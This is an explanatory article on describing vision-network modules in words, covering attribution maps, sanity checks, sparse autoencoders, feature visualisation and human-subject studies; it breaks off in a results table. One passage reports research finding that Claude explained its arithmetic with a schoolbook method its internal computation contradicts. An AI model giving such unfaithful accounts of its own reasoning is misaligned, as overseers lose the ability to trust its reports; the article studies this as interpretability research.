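# Describing neural network modules in words: the limits of heatmaps and feature visualisations, and the methods that go beyond them

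## Network modules, pictures of them and descriptions in words

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically using examples. An engineer who reads the weights learns almost nothing about why the network labelled a particular photo "Labrador retriever". Explainable AI tries to make such systems understandable. For networks that process images, the field has mostly produced pictures, such as coloured overlays on a photo or synthetic images that strongly activate some part of the network. A person or another model must then look at the picture and describe in words what that part does, but this step often fails.

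### The parts of an image classifier

Much of this research used GoogLeNet, an image classifier that some papers call InceptionV1 and that is small by the standards of 2026. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) chose it because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". Other networks are probably harder to interpret, so results on GoogLeNet may overstate how well the methods work.

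GoogLeNet receives a photo as red, green and blue values for every pixel and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 classes. The layers in between, called hidden layers, each compute new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. Early layers respond to edges, and later layers respond to shapes and parts of objects.

A module is any part of the network that a researcher can study separately. The smallest is the neuron, a unit that outputs a single number, its activation. GoogLeNet runs the same detectors at every position in the image, so the activations of one layer form a three-dimensional block, with two axes for position and a third for the detector. Each cell is a neuron at one position. The cells for one detector make up a channel, and one channel in GoogLeNet responds to floppy ears. Researchers often say "neuron" when they mean a whole channel.

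Combinations of channels can matter too. The activations at one position can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per channel. A direction in that space is a fixed set of weights on the channels, and its activation is the weighted sum of theirs. *Feature Visualization* (2017) added a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron, and the image that produced the highest sum was a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions also often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons.

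That raises the problem of which directions to study. Single neurons are an imperfect choice because some respond to unrelated things: the appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows one that reacts to turtle shells and also to fretted instruments. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so that features must share. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that tries to undo the sharing. It learns to rewrite each list of activations x as

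x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each f(x) is a number for how strongly that feature is present. There are more features than numbers in x, but only a few may be active at once. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, enforce this by keeping the k largest values of f out of 8,192 and setting the rest to zero. Other versions penalise activity during training.

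Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of GoogLeNet, using two to eight times as many features as each layer had dimensions. One neuron in these layers was already known to respond, unusually, to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton raised the penalty on activity, the third feature shrank and the other two grew, which suggests that the third was a by-product of the method. The examples are hand-picked, and Gorton calls the report very early. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, still found features with several unrelated meanings in an aircraft classifier.

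GoogLeNet has no attention heads, an important kind of module found in transformers, the design behind today's language models and many vision models. At each position, which may be a piece of a word or a patch of an image, a head computes how much information to draw from every other position and mixes it in accordingly. A head outputs a list of numbers rather than a single number, so *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) leaves heads out of its framework, which covers neurons, channels, directions and autoencoder features.

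### Four kinds of picture

Suppose GoogLeNet classifies a photo of a dog as "Labrador retriever". An attribution map, also called a saliency map, colours the photo by how much each part contributed to that classification. An activation map colours the same photo by where one module, say the floppy-ear channel, is active. The two maps can look nearly identical, but they show different things. The channel may be strongly active on a second dog in the background that had little effect on the classification.

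Both maps are about a single photo. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares using such pictures with trying to map a forest by inspecting one tree at a time.

Feature visualisation creates an image that activates a module, starting from random noise instead of a photo. The procedure computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the module's activation, changes the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats. Without further constraints, the result is mostly high-frequency noise that happens to activate the module. Researchers therefore penalise such noise, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps so that only patterns that still activate the module after these changes remain.

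*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) defines a neuron's exemplar set as every real input on which its activation exceeds a threshold. That set is far too large to collect, so the paper uses the 15 images in a dataset that activate the neuron most, and marks the regions where it is active. Gorton was concerned that the top images alone might give an incomplete picture, and sampled from ten bands of activation strength instead.

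| Picture | Question it answers | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Which parts of this photo contributed to "Labrador retriever"? | One input and one output |
| Activation map | Where in this photo is the floppy-ear channel active? | One input and one module |
| Feature visualisation | What image would excite the channel most? | The module in general |
| Exemplars | Which real photos excite the channel most? | The module in general, as far as the dataset reaches |

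### Who does the naming

With all four pictures, the viewer has to supply the description. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of a GoogLeNet channel that is better described as detecting fur texture than the tops of dogs' heads. A reasonable viewer would choose the dogs' heads after seeing only the first synthetic image, which has eyes and downward-curving edges. But when the researchers generated several images and pushed them to differ, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. The exemplars broadly fitted the fur description, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

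Heatmaps also leave unclear what the network has learned. A bright patch on a bird could mean that it has learned "bird beak" or just "bright area", as Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025) point out in *xAI-CV*. With exemplars, users must look through the images and find a common pattern themselves, which *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, calls highly susceptible to human bias.

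Handing the job to an AI viewer does not remove the difficulty. Ferrando and colleagues gave a vision-language model the five photos that most excited an autoencoder feature, and it answered with a bird perched on a branch. They then tried something else: they fed in a blank white image, added the feature's direction to the activations, and asked the model what it saw. This time the answer was a tangle of thin branches with small dark berries. The researchers looked closely at the 300 features on which the two approaches differed most. Naming from photos with a heatmap overlay had turned a background feature into an animal in 125 cases. When they covered everything outside the active patches, the count fell to about 20. So much of the error came from whatever else tended to be in the photo. (The blank-image method has its own troubles, and on most of their tests it did worse overall.)

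Descriptions in words are useful mainly because networks have too many parts for anyone to look through. GoogLeNet has hundreds of channels in a layer and tens of thousands of neurons, and pipelines for language models handle millions of features. Engineers can search written descriptions instead. Hernandez and colleagues used generated descriptions to audit classifiers trained on photos with blurred faces for neurons that responded to human faces. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, attached language to features of medical images so that a written query could retrieve matching scans. People outside the field, who have no training in reading heatmaps, also need some account of what a system is doing.

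*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* objects that reducing a detector to words loses information even when the concept is familiar. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in droopiness, in length and in what surrounds the ear, but the label "floppy ear" doesn't distinguish them. Other patterns are easy to recognise but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may also learn distinctions that people do not make. A longer description can separate the ear detectors, but it is much less clear that it can capture distinctions people do not make.

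### What a description claims

A description of a module is a claim that can be true or false. When the network runs on an input x, the module outputs a number, a(x). An input-side description is a claim about the function from x to a(x), namely that certain inputs make the number high and others leave it low. Oikarinen and colleagues accordingly treat a good description as a human-readable approximation of that function.

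A description of a neuron must also be right about the inputs that leave its activity low, which is easy to forget. For a neuron that is active only on cats and dogs, "dog" is too narrow a description, and "animal" is too broad because it also predicts activity on bears and flamingos. Someone who looks only at a gallery of exemplars cannot catch the second mistake, because "animal" fits every photo that excites the neuron and the gallery contains no others.

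An output-side description is a claim about how a module affects the layers after it. Researchers can test it by setting the module's activation to a chosen value, leaving the other modules in its layer unchanged, and recording how the network's output changes. A module's effect can differ greatly from what activates it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language-model feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but makes the model more likely to write about war when amplified. Either description alone would mislead, but together they show that the feature promotes "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The researchers' descriptions based on activating inputs were also generally worse at capturing how features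 affected the model's text. For an image classifier, the equivalent experiment is to suppress a feature and measure the change in the class scores, as Sharma did with aircraft.

Describing a module is different from explaining a single prediction. "This channel responds to floppy ears" is a claim about the channel across all photos, which reviews of the field call a global explanation. "The network answered Labrador because of the ears" is a local explanation, which concerns one photo and needs evidence that the ears contributed to that answer. A true global description does not establish a local one, because the floppy-ear channel may be active on a photo whose label depended on something else.

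### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept confusing two properties of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may rely on reasoning that the model never used. They add that people cannot test faithfulness by inspecting the explanation, since anyone who understood the model would not need one. They also want faithfulness measured in degrees, because every explanation simplifies and so is wrong somewhere.

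Attribution maps can look like sensible pictures of an object while carrying almost no information about the network. In a well-known test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the networks had learned was left. Faithful maps should have changed drastically, but those from a popular method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple routine that outlines shapes and involves no training.

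Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM did pass the check, which researchers still run on new methods. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports that, over 100 photos, its maps for a trained network and a randomised one had an average correlation of only 0.28. Passing is a low bar, because it shows only that a map depends on the weights.

Descriptions in words can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) found that the company's language model Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel computations, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is a plausible account but is contradicted by the evidence from inside the model.

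The third property is simulatability, which is how well someone can predict the network's behaviour given the explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tests it in two ways. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict the output for a changed input. In over 2,100 responses, people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them with the counterfactual task.

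A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heatmaps are rigged to highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with these heatmaps, even though none of them would show how the classifier reached its prediction.

Because human studies are expensive, researchers now often use a language model in place of the person who predicts. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested such simulators on samples balanced so that the classifier under study was wrong half the time. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. Language models that received only the task and the class names, with no explanation, scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and adding explanations raised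 the scores only slightly. The simulators seem mostly to have solved the task themselves and made many of the same mistakes as the classifier, so a high score means little until researchers subtract the simulator's score without explanations.

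## Why heatmaps locate evidence without naming it

An attribution method starts from the score S that a classifier gives a class, such as "Labrador retriever", for a photo x. It then assigns each pixel a share of the responsibility for that score. The popular methods do not all measure the same kind of responsibility.

### Ways to score a pixel

The simplest method uses the gradient to measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel. For pixel i, the gradient is ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. Several popular methods modify the gradient. Gradient × input multiplies it by the pixel's own value. SmoothGrad reduces speckle by averaging the gradients of many noisy copies of the photo. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient backward through the network.

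Integrated gradients measures contribution instead. It needs a baseline x′, usually a black image, that stands for the absence of any evidence. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the photo, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the distance the pixel moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photo. The pixel scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), the difference between the outputs for the photo and the baseline.

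A toy classifier with three pixels shows how sensitivity and contribution come apart:

S = x₁ + 10 · min(x₂, 1) + 5x₃

The middle term grows with x₂ until x₂ reaches 1, and then stays at 10. For the input (2, 3, 0), the score is 2 + 10 + 0 = 12. The gradient for x₂ is 0 because a small change has no effect when x₂ is above 1, yet x₂ contributed 10 of the 12 points. The gradient for x₃ is 5, the largest of the three, although x₃ contributed nothing. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros recovers the contributions. As x₂ goes from 0 to 3, its gradient is 10 for the first third of the path and 0 after that. The average gradient is therefore 10/3, which multiplied by the distance of 3 gives 10.

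Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output. Each unit divides its score among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each one supplied. In the example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ supplied 2, 10 and 0 of the 12 points, so LRP assigns them those amounts. Many networks contain only ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. Adebayo and colleagues note that if such a network also adds no constants, a basic version of LRP gives the same map as gradient × input. The two differ in this example because x₂ is capped.

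| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of ones | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| LRP | 2 | 10 | 0 |

All of these rows are correct. With a baseline of ones, which has a score of 16, x₃ gets −5 because its absence now lowers the score. The gradient is useful for deciding which pixel to change. Finding where the 12 points came from requires a measure of contribution and a choice of what to compare the photo with.

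Grad-CAM scores regions rather than pixels. It uses the channels of a late layer, where Aᵏ is the grid of activations of channel k. Each channel gets a weight αₖ, the average over all positions of the gradient of S with respect to that channel's activations. The map is then

ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + α₃A³ + …)

stretched to the size of the photo. Suppose that the layer has only two positions, left and right. An ear channel has weight 0.5 and activations 4 and 0, and a fur channel has weight 1 and activations 3 and 1. The map is 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 5 on the left and 1 on the right. If the fur channel had been inactive on the left and the ear channel had reached 10, the left side would also have been 5. The network keeps ears and fur apart in separate channels, and Grad-CAM loses the distinction when it adds them up.

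*Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) notes that Grad-CAM maps look smooth while integrated-gradients maps look grainy. It also reports that Grad-CAM, which relies on gradients at the photo itself, can miss a contribution whose gradient has vanished, as happened to x₂.

### From a bright region to a concept

Suppose that a map highlights a bird's head, and a viewer concludes that the network recognised the bird by the red stripe there. Written out, the inference is:

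1. The map gives the head a high score.
2. High scores mark pixels that contributed to the network's output.
3. The head has a red stripe.
4. Of everything in the head that could have contributed, the red stripe did.
5. So the network used the red stripe.

Anyone can check that the map is bright at the head and that the photo has a stripe there. Whether high scores mark real contributions depends on the method, and researchers can test this by covering the high-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in S. But the map can't show whether the stripe mattered or something else in the head did, because each pixel belongs to a colour, a texture and a shape, and the map has one number for all three. Covering the head removes all three together, so it can't separate them either. Recolouring the stripe while keeping its outline could test the effect of colour, but that evidence would come from the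 edited photo, not the heatmap. To claim that the network generally recognises this species by its red stripe, researchers would need the same evidence from many other photos.

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) computed a heatmap for a photo that a network had classified as a Northern Flicker. The map was brightest on the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether colour or shape had been decisive, or how much the head counted compared with the feathers. Across species, their maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, so comparing the maps of two species reveals little about how the network tells them apart.

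The brightest region can draw attention away from the most important feature. When the researchers split the flicker's map by channel, using the method in their title, the most relevant feature was a dotted texture, which they located on the torso. The researchers named the features themselves by looking at example images. They found something similar in a model that estimates age from faces. The maps highlighted the eyes for a young child, an adult and a person over 60, but the channels behind the predictions seemed to respond to large irises for the child and heavy wrinkles for the person over 60.

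### The semantic match argument

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, trace the problem to the form of the heatmap. People ask for explanations because they cannot read a matrix of weights, but a heatmap is also a matrix of numbers and needs translating into something people understand. Laying it over the photo makes this translation feel automatic, because the viewer sees a dog's head under the bright colours and assumes the numbers mean "dog's head".

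Their main illustration, borrowed from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is a photo of a Siberian husky. The heatmap for the class "Siberian husky" covers the snout and a paw, which seems sensible, but the heatmap for "transverse flute" looks almost identical. If the first map means that the network recognised a husky's face, it is unclear what the second one means.

They define an explanation as having semantic match when it has a clear meaning and translates unambiguously into human terms with the same meaning. The explanation must then occur exactly when a person would apply the concept. If an input without a dog's head produces the "dog's head" heatmap, the match has failed.

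Cinà and colleagues do not conclude that attribution is useless. They distinguish low-level features, the single entries in the input, from high-level features, which are patterns across many entries. A pixel's colour value means nothing alone, so in images only the patterns have meaning. In a patient's record, a single entry can have meaning, such as a systolic blood pressure of 180. If an explanation of a risk model gives that entry a high score, the score may be wrong, but it clearly refers to blood pressure. A doctor can therefore dispute it, for instance because the patient's medication explains the reading. For patterns, in patient records as in images, the scores do not show how the model combines the entries. Kidney damage, for example, shows up in a combination of two laboratory values, and high scores on both do not establish that the model has combined them as a doctor would.

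For patterns, the researchers propose a test. Suppose that a heatmap e seems to highlight an animal's tail. A tester then has to answer two questions:

- Does every input and output that produces a heatmap similar to e have its highlight on a tail?
- Does every picture of an animal with a tail produce a heatmap similar to e?

The pictures need not all have the same label, since a network could use tails to recognise both dogs and panthers.

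The proposal is an untested sketch, and "similar" is hard to define. Tails appear in different places and at different angles, so comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel would not work. The test is also better at refuting a translation than at confirming one, because two positive answers would show only that highlights and tails coincide in the pictures tried. A network that responds to any long, thin strip of fur would pass if every such strip in the collection happened to be a tail.

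The two maps in the flute example could both be faithful, because the pixels of a husky's face may strongly affect many class scores, including the flute score, through different channels and in different directions. The example therefore doesn't show that the maps are inaccurate, though the argument about meaning still holds. *CASE* (2025) reports that popular methods often produce nearly identical maps for different labels on one photo, and proposes a method with less overlap between classes.

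### Checking the map against the network

High scores may not mark real contributions, although we have assumed so far that they do. In the randomisation check by Adebayo and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation maps barely changed as the network lost its learned weights. In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. The networks did so with over 95% accuracy but could only guess on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps for these networks differed clearly from the maps for properly trained ones, but on handwritten digits, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

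After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, and random numbers multiplied by a picture still look like the picture. But the signs of the scores had changed so much that the correlation with the original map was around zero.

Replies came quickly, often from people with a stake in the methods. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent, against an earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. That paper had reported correlations near 1 between the maps of trained and randomised networks. Sundararajan and Taly blamed the analysis for ignoring the signs of the scores and for counting black pixels, which make up nearly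 80% of a typical digit image and always score zero against a black baseline. Without the black pixels the correlation fell to about 0.4, which is what two lists of random numbers reach when both are multiplied by the same image. With the signs restored it fell to 0. They added that they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy. Their reply defends the scores better than the images, since a user who views a map without signs still sees the digit whatever the network has learned.

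Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. A digit image contains only a digit, so a correct map would show the digit, but an untrained network may produce a similar map. They therefore built tasks with a known answer. In one, each image paired an object from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. Example maps for the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while maps for an untrained network highlighted both halves. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

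Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, went further and argued that the check wrongly favours maps that change most, so maps of pure noise, which change completely, would score best. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. In ResNet-34, even the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomised a layer, partly because such networks have connections that skip layers. When the researchers instead blurred the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, a method that several of them had developed, beat the plain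 gradient and integrated gradients.

Both sides agree that a heatmap should depend on the network's weights, but they disagree about what failing the check proves. The check's critics have the better case, because Guided Backpropagation fails it on ordinary photos yet marks the right object on tasks with a known answer and does well when researchers blur pixels. The check is therefore useful as a warning, but it cannot rank methods.

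### Disagreement between methods

Two methods often produce different maps for the same photo. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with LIME, which hides random groups of pixels and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. On a standard set of everyday photos, the area that both maps highlighted was often less than 40% of the total area they highlighted. An earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, summarised in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable.

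These figures make the problem look worse than it is. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is evidence of error only if the methods measure the same quantity, and most comparisons do not meet that condition. In the toy example, the gradient ranks x₃ first and integrated gradients ranks x₂ first, and both are correct. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement as a reason for further checks, but warns that methods that agree can all be wrong.

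Tasks with known answers avoid the difficulty. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used datasets whose labels follow from logical rules, so they knew which inputs a correct classification required. Every saliency method they analysed missed some of the necessary information in at least some situations.

One problem is that researchers have not agreed on what saliency maps are for. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) separates questions that a single map usually mixes together, such as "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?" Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Most existing tests cover only questions like "Why husky?" For comparisons between two classes, the researchers propose blacking out the highlighted pixels in steps, from 10% to 90% of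 the image, and recording how far the rival class gains on the predicted one. This would make it clearer which question a map addresses, but the map would still only highlight a region, and a viewer would have to work out what in the fur made the difference.

### What people learn from heatmaps

A heatmap could be ambiguous in principle and still teach people something. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, one of the larger experiments on the question, with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photos with the network's predictions, then predicted its output on seven new photos. Some saw a heatmap with each study photo, some saw no heatmap, and a control group saw a map that marked eye-catching areas and had nothing to do with the network. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, so a map could help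 only by teaching a rule that carried over to new photos.

The researchers chose three tasks, each with a different image classifier. The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. The second separated two families of leaves that a layperson could not tell apart by shape. The third was a standard classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives participants' accuracy relative to that of the group without heatmaps, so 1.00 means no benefit.

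| What participants saw | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (cover patches, record the change) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

People who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the network's answers for huskies and wolves in the last round, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no map for these images. The benefit for leaves was smaller, and significant only for the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, while no method helped with foxes.

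Colin and colleagues tested three explanations for the failure with foxes. The best predictor of whether heatmaps helped was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Snow looks nothing like a wolf, so a viewer who knows which region the network uses can guess the rule. The highlighted parts of a kit fox and a red fox look much alike, and a viewer who knows that the ears matter still can't tell whether the network uses their width or their pointedness. Neither visual complexity nor unfaithful maps explained the failure. A standard faithfulness score did not predict which maps helped, and if anything the more faithful ones helped slightly less.

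This is the where/what gap measured in people, but the evidence for the cause is a correlation across three tasks that differed in many other ways. The participants were also not experts, and someone who knows foxes might have learned more from the same maps. Each task had only two classes.

A heatmap of a medical scan may not mark the place where a doctor would see the disease. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study of seven heatmap methods on chest X-rays, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. Radiologists outlined the signs of 10 conditions, including lung lesions and edema, and the researchers compared the heatmaps with the outlines. They measured the overlap in area, and also used a more lenient measure that did not require a map to cover the whole abnormality. Grad-CAM was generally the most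 accurate, but all seven methods did significantly worse than a human radiologist. The researchers could not establish whether the heatmap methods caused the errors. A map may miss a lesion because the method is inaccurate, or because the network relied on something else in the scan. In both cases a doctor should not treat the bright area as the location of the disease, but a developer would need to fix the heatmap method in the first case and the network in the second.

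The problem persists in newer models. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) tested how well seven heatmap methods could locate objects and figures in artworks when applied to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Schneider drew a box around the largest highlighted area and counted a success if its overlap with the correct box was at least 0.5. Even with the most favourable brightness threshold, the best method succeeded in only 15% of cases on one collection and 30% on another. For small objects, the rates were 2% and 7%.

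### When a location is enough

Heatmaps are most useful when the location alone is surprising. The clearest case is the husky and wolf classifier. A viewer who expects the network to use the animal, but sees the snow highlighted instead, learns that something is wrong without having to name a feature. Somani and Prasad saw maps that highlighted the perch or the foliage instead of the bird, and others that highlighted the dark edges of a photo. They also cite medical classifiers whose maps highlighted ruler marks and air bubbles.

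A watermark would be an even easier case. If a classifier's score for "horse" depended on a photographer's mark in the corner, a faithful map would highlight that corner. The developer would not need to know whether the network had picked up the letters, their colour or their edges, because none of them should affect the score. The developer could then cover the mark and check whether the classifier still predicted "horse".

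## What people learn about a neuron from synthetic and real example images

Feature visualisations and exemplars are images that excite a module, and the viewer has to work out what they have in common. Synthetic images seem to have an advantage because they can show a feature in isolation. Photos of a dog's eye nearly always include the rest of the face, so they may not show whether a neuron needs the whole face, while an optimisation procedure can produce an eye on its own. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether people learn more from synthetic images than from real ones.

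### From noise to an image

With the network's weights fixed, feature visualisation looks for the image x on which a chosen neuron or channel has the highest activation, a(x):

x* = argmax a(x)

Nobody can try every image, so the procedure climbs from random noise, and each step moves the pixels a little way along the gradient:

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η sets the size of the step. According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), gradient ascent can be expected to reach only a local maximum, an image that small changes cannot improve. Another starting point may lead to a different image.

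For a class such as "Labrador retriever", researchers also have to choose whether to maximise the network's raw score for that class or the probability it computes from the scores for all classes. *Feature Visualization* found that raw scores gave better images. The easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes unlikely, which doesn't require anything that looks like a Labrador.

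The high-frequency noise that appears without constraints seems to come partly from layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, which leaves checkerboard patterns in the gradient. To suppress it, researchers add penalties to the objective. *SALVE* (2025), which applies the method to sparse-autoencoder features, uses two of them:

a(x) − λ₁‖x‖² − λ₂TV(x)

The term ‖x‖² penalises large pixel values, and TV(x), the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The two λs weight these penalties. *SALVE* also transforms the image at random before each step. In *Feature Visualization*, which made this technique popular, each of 2,560 steps shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. The procedure also adjusted waves of different frequencies rather than single pixels, which changes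 the path of the optimisation and possibly the final image.

### How the constraints shape the description

A toy example shows how much a penalty can matter. Suppose an image contains only fine stripes of strength s and an orange patch of strength c, and a neuron computes a = 3s + 2c. With a penalty of 0.5s² + 0.5c², the image that maximises a minus the penalty has s = 3 and c = 2, and a viewer might say "tiger fur". With a heavier penalty on fine detail, 3s² + 0.5c², the best image has s = 0.5 and c = 2. Its stripes are faint, so the viewer would probably say "orange", even though the neuron hasn't changed and responds more to stripes than to orange.

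Constraints used in practice have similar effects. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at every step, removes noise but also weakens genuine edges, so a viewer may underestimate the importance of fine texture. Generating several images and rewarding differences between them, which helped with the fur-texture channel, also showed that another GoogLeNet channel responds to many kinds of ball. But this reward can also add unrelated details, such as eyes.

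The strongest constraint is a learned prior, a generative model trained on real photos that keeps the search close to realistic images. It gives the most photorealistic results, but the generator may add details that don't affect the neuron. If a neuron responds only to beaks, the generator may add the rest of the bird, and the viewer will conclude that the neuron responds to birds. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that it is difficult to separate the generator's contribution from that of the network under study.

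A viewer who names a neuron from a synthetic image is partly describing the constraints used to generate the image. The image is hard to read if these constraints are weak, but strengthening them brings back the misleading correlations that synthetic images were supposed to avoid.

### Synthetic images against photos

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could use synthetic or real example images to predict the activations of channels inside GoogLeNet. Participants had to pick which of two photos strongly excited a channel; the other excited it very little. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For reference, they saw nine images that strongly excited the channel and nine at the opposite extreme. These were either all synthetic, made with the method from *Feature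 Visualization*, or all photos.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photos. With photos, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right, and were more often certain of their answers. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Results were also similar whether the researchers picked channels at random or chose ones that seemed easy to interpret.

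The researchers had meant the photos only as a baseline. Both kinds of image were clearly useful, but the researchers made the task as easy as they could, because they wanted to measure the best possible performance. A participant can also pick the right photo by matching colours or textures, without being able to say what the channel detects. The researchers were often surprised that participants had chosen correctly.

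### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

*Feature Visualization* had made a more specific claim for synthetic images: that they separate what causes a neuron to respond from what only tends to appear alongside the cause. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the neuron's response changes when part of a photo disappears. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could do this, with 323 online workers and two of the researchers themselves as participants.

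Researchers took a photo that strongly excited a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies. They covered a square patch in each, choosing the position that reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the channel more. For reference, different groups saw synthetic images, photos, a mixture of the two, photos blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or no images.

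| Task and reference images | Synthetic | Photos | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong or weak photo, 9 strong and 9 weak references, first experiment | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| The same task, second experiment | 72% | 91% | – |
| Strong or weak photo, 1 strong reference | 64% | 73% | – |
| Which covered patch matters less, 9 strong references | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

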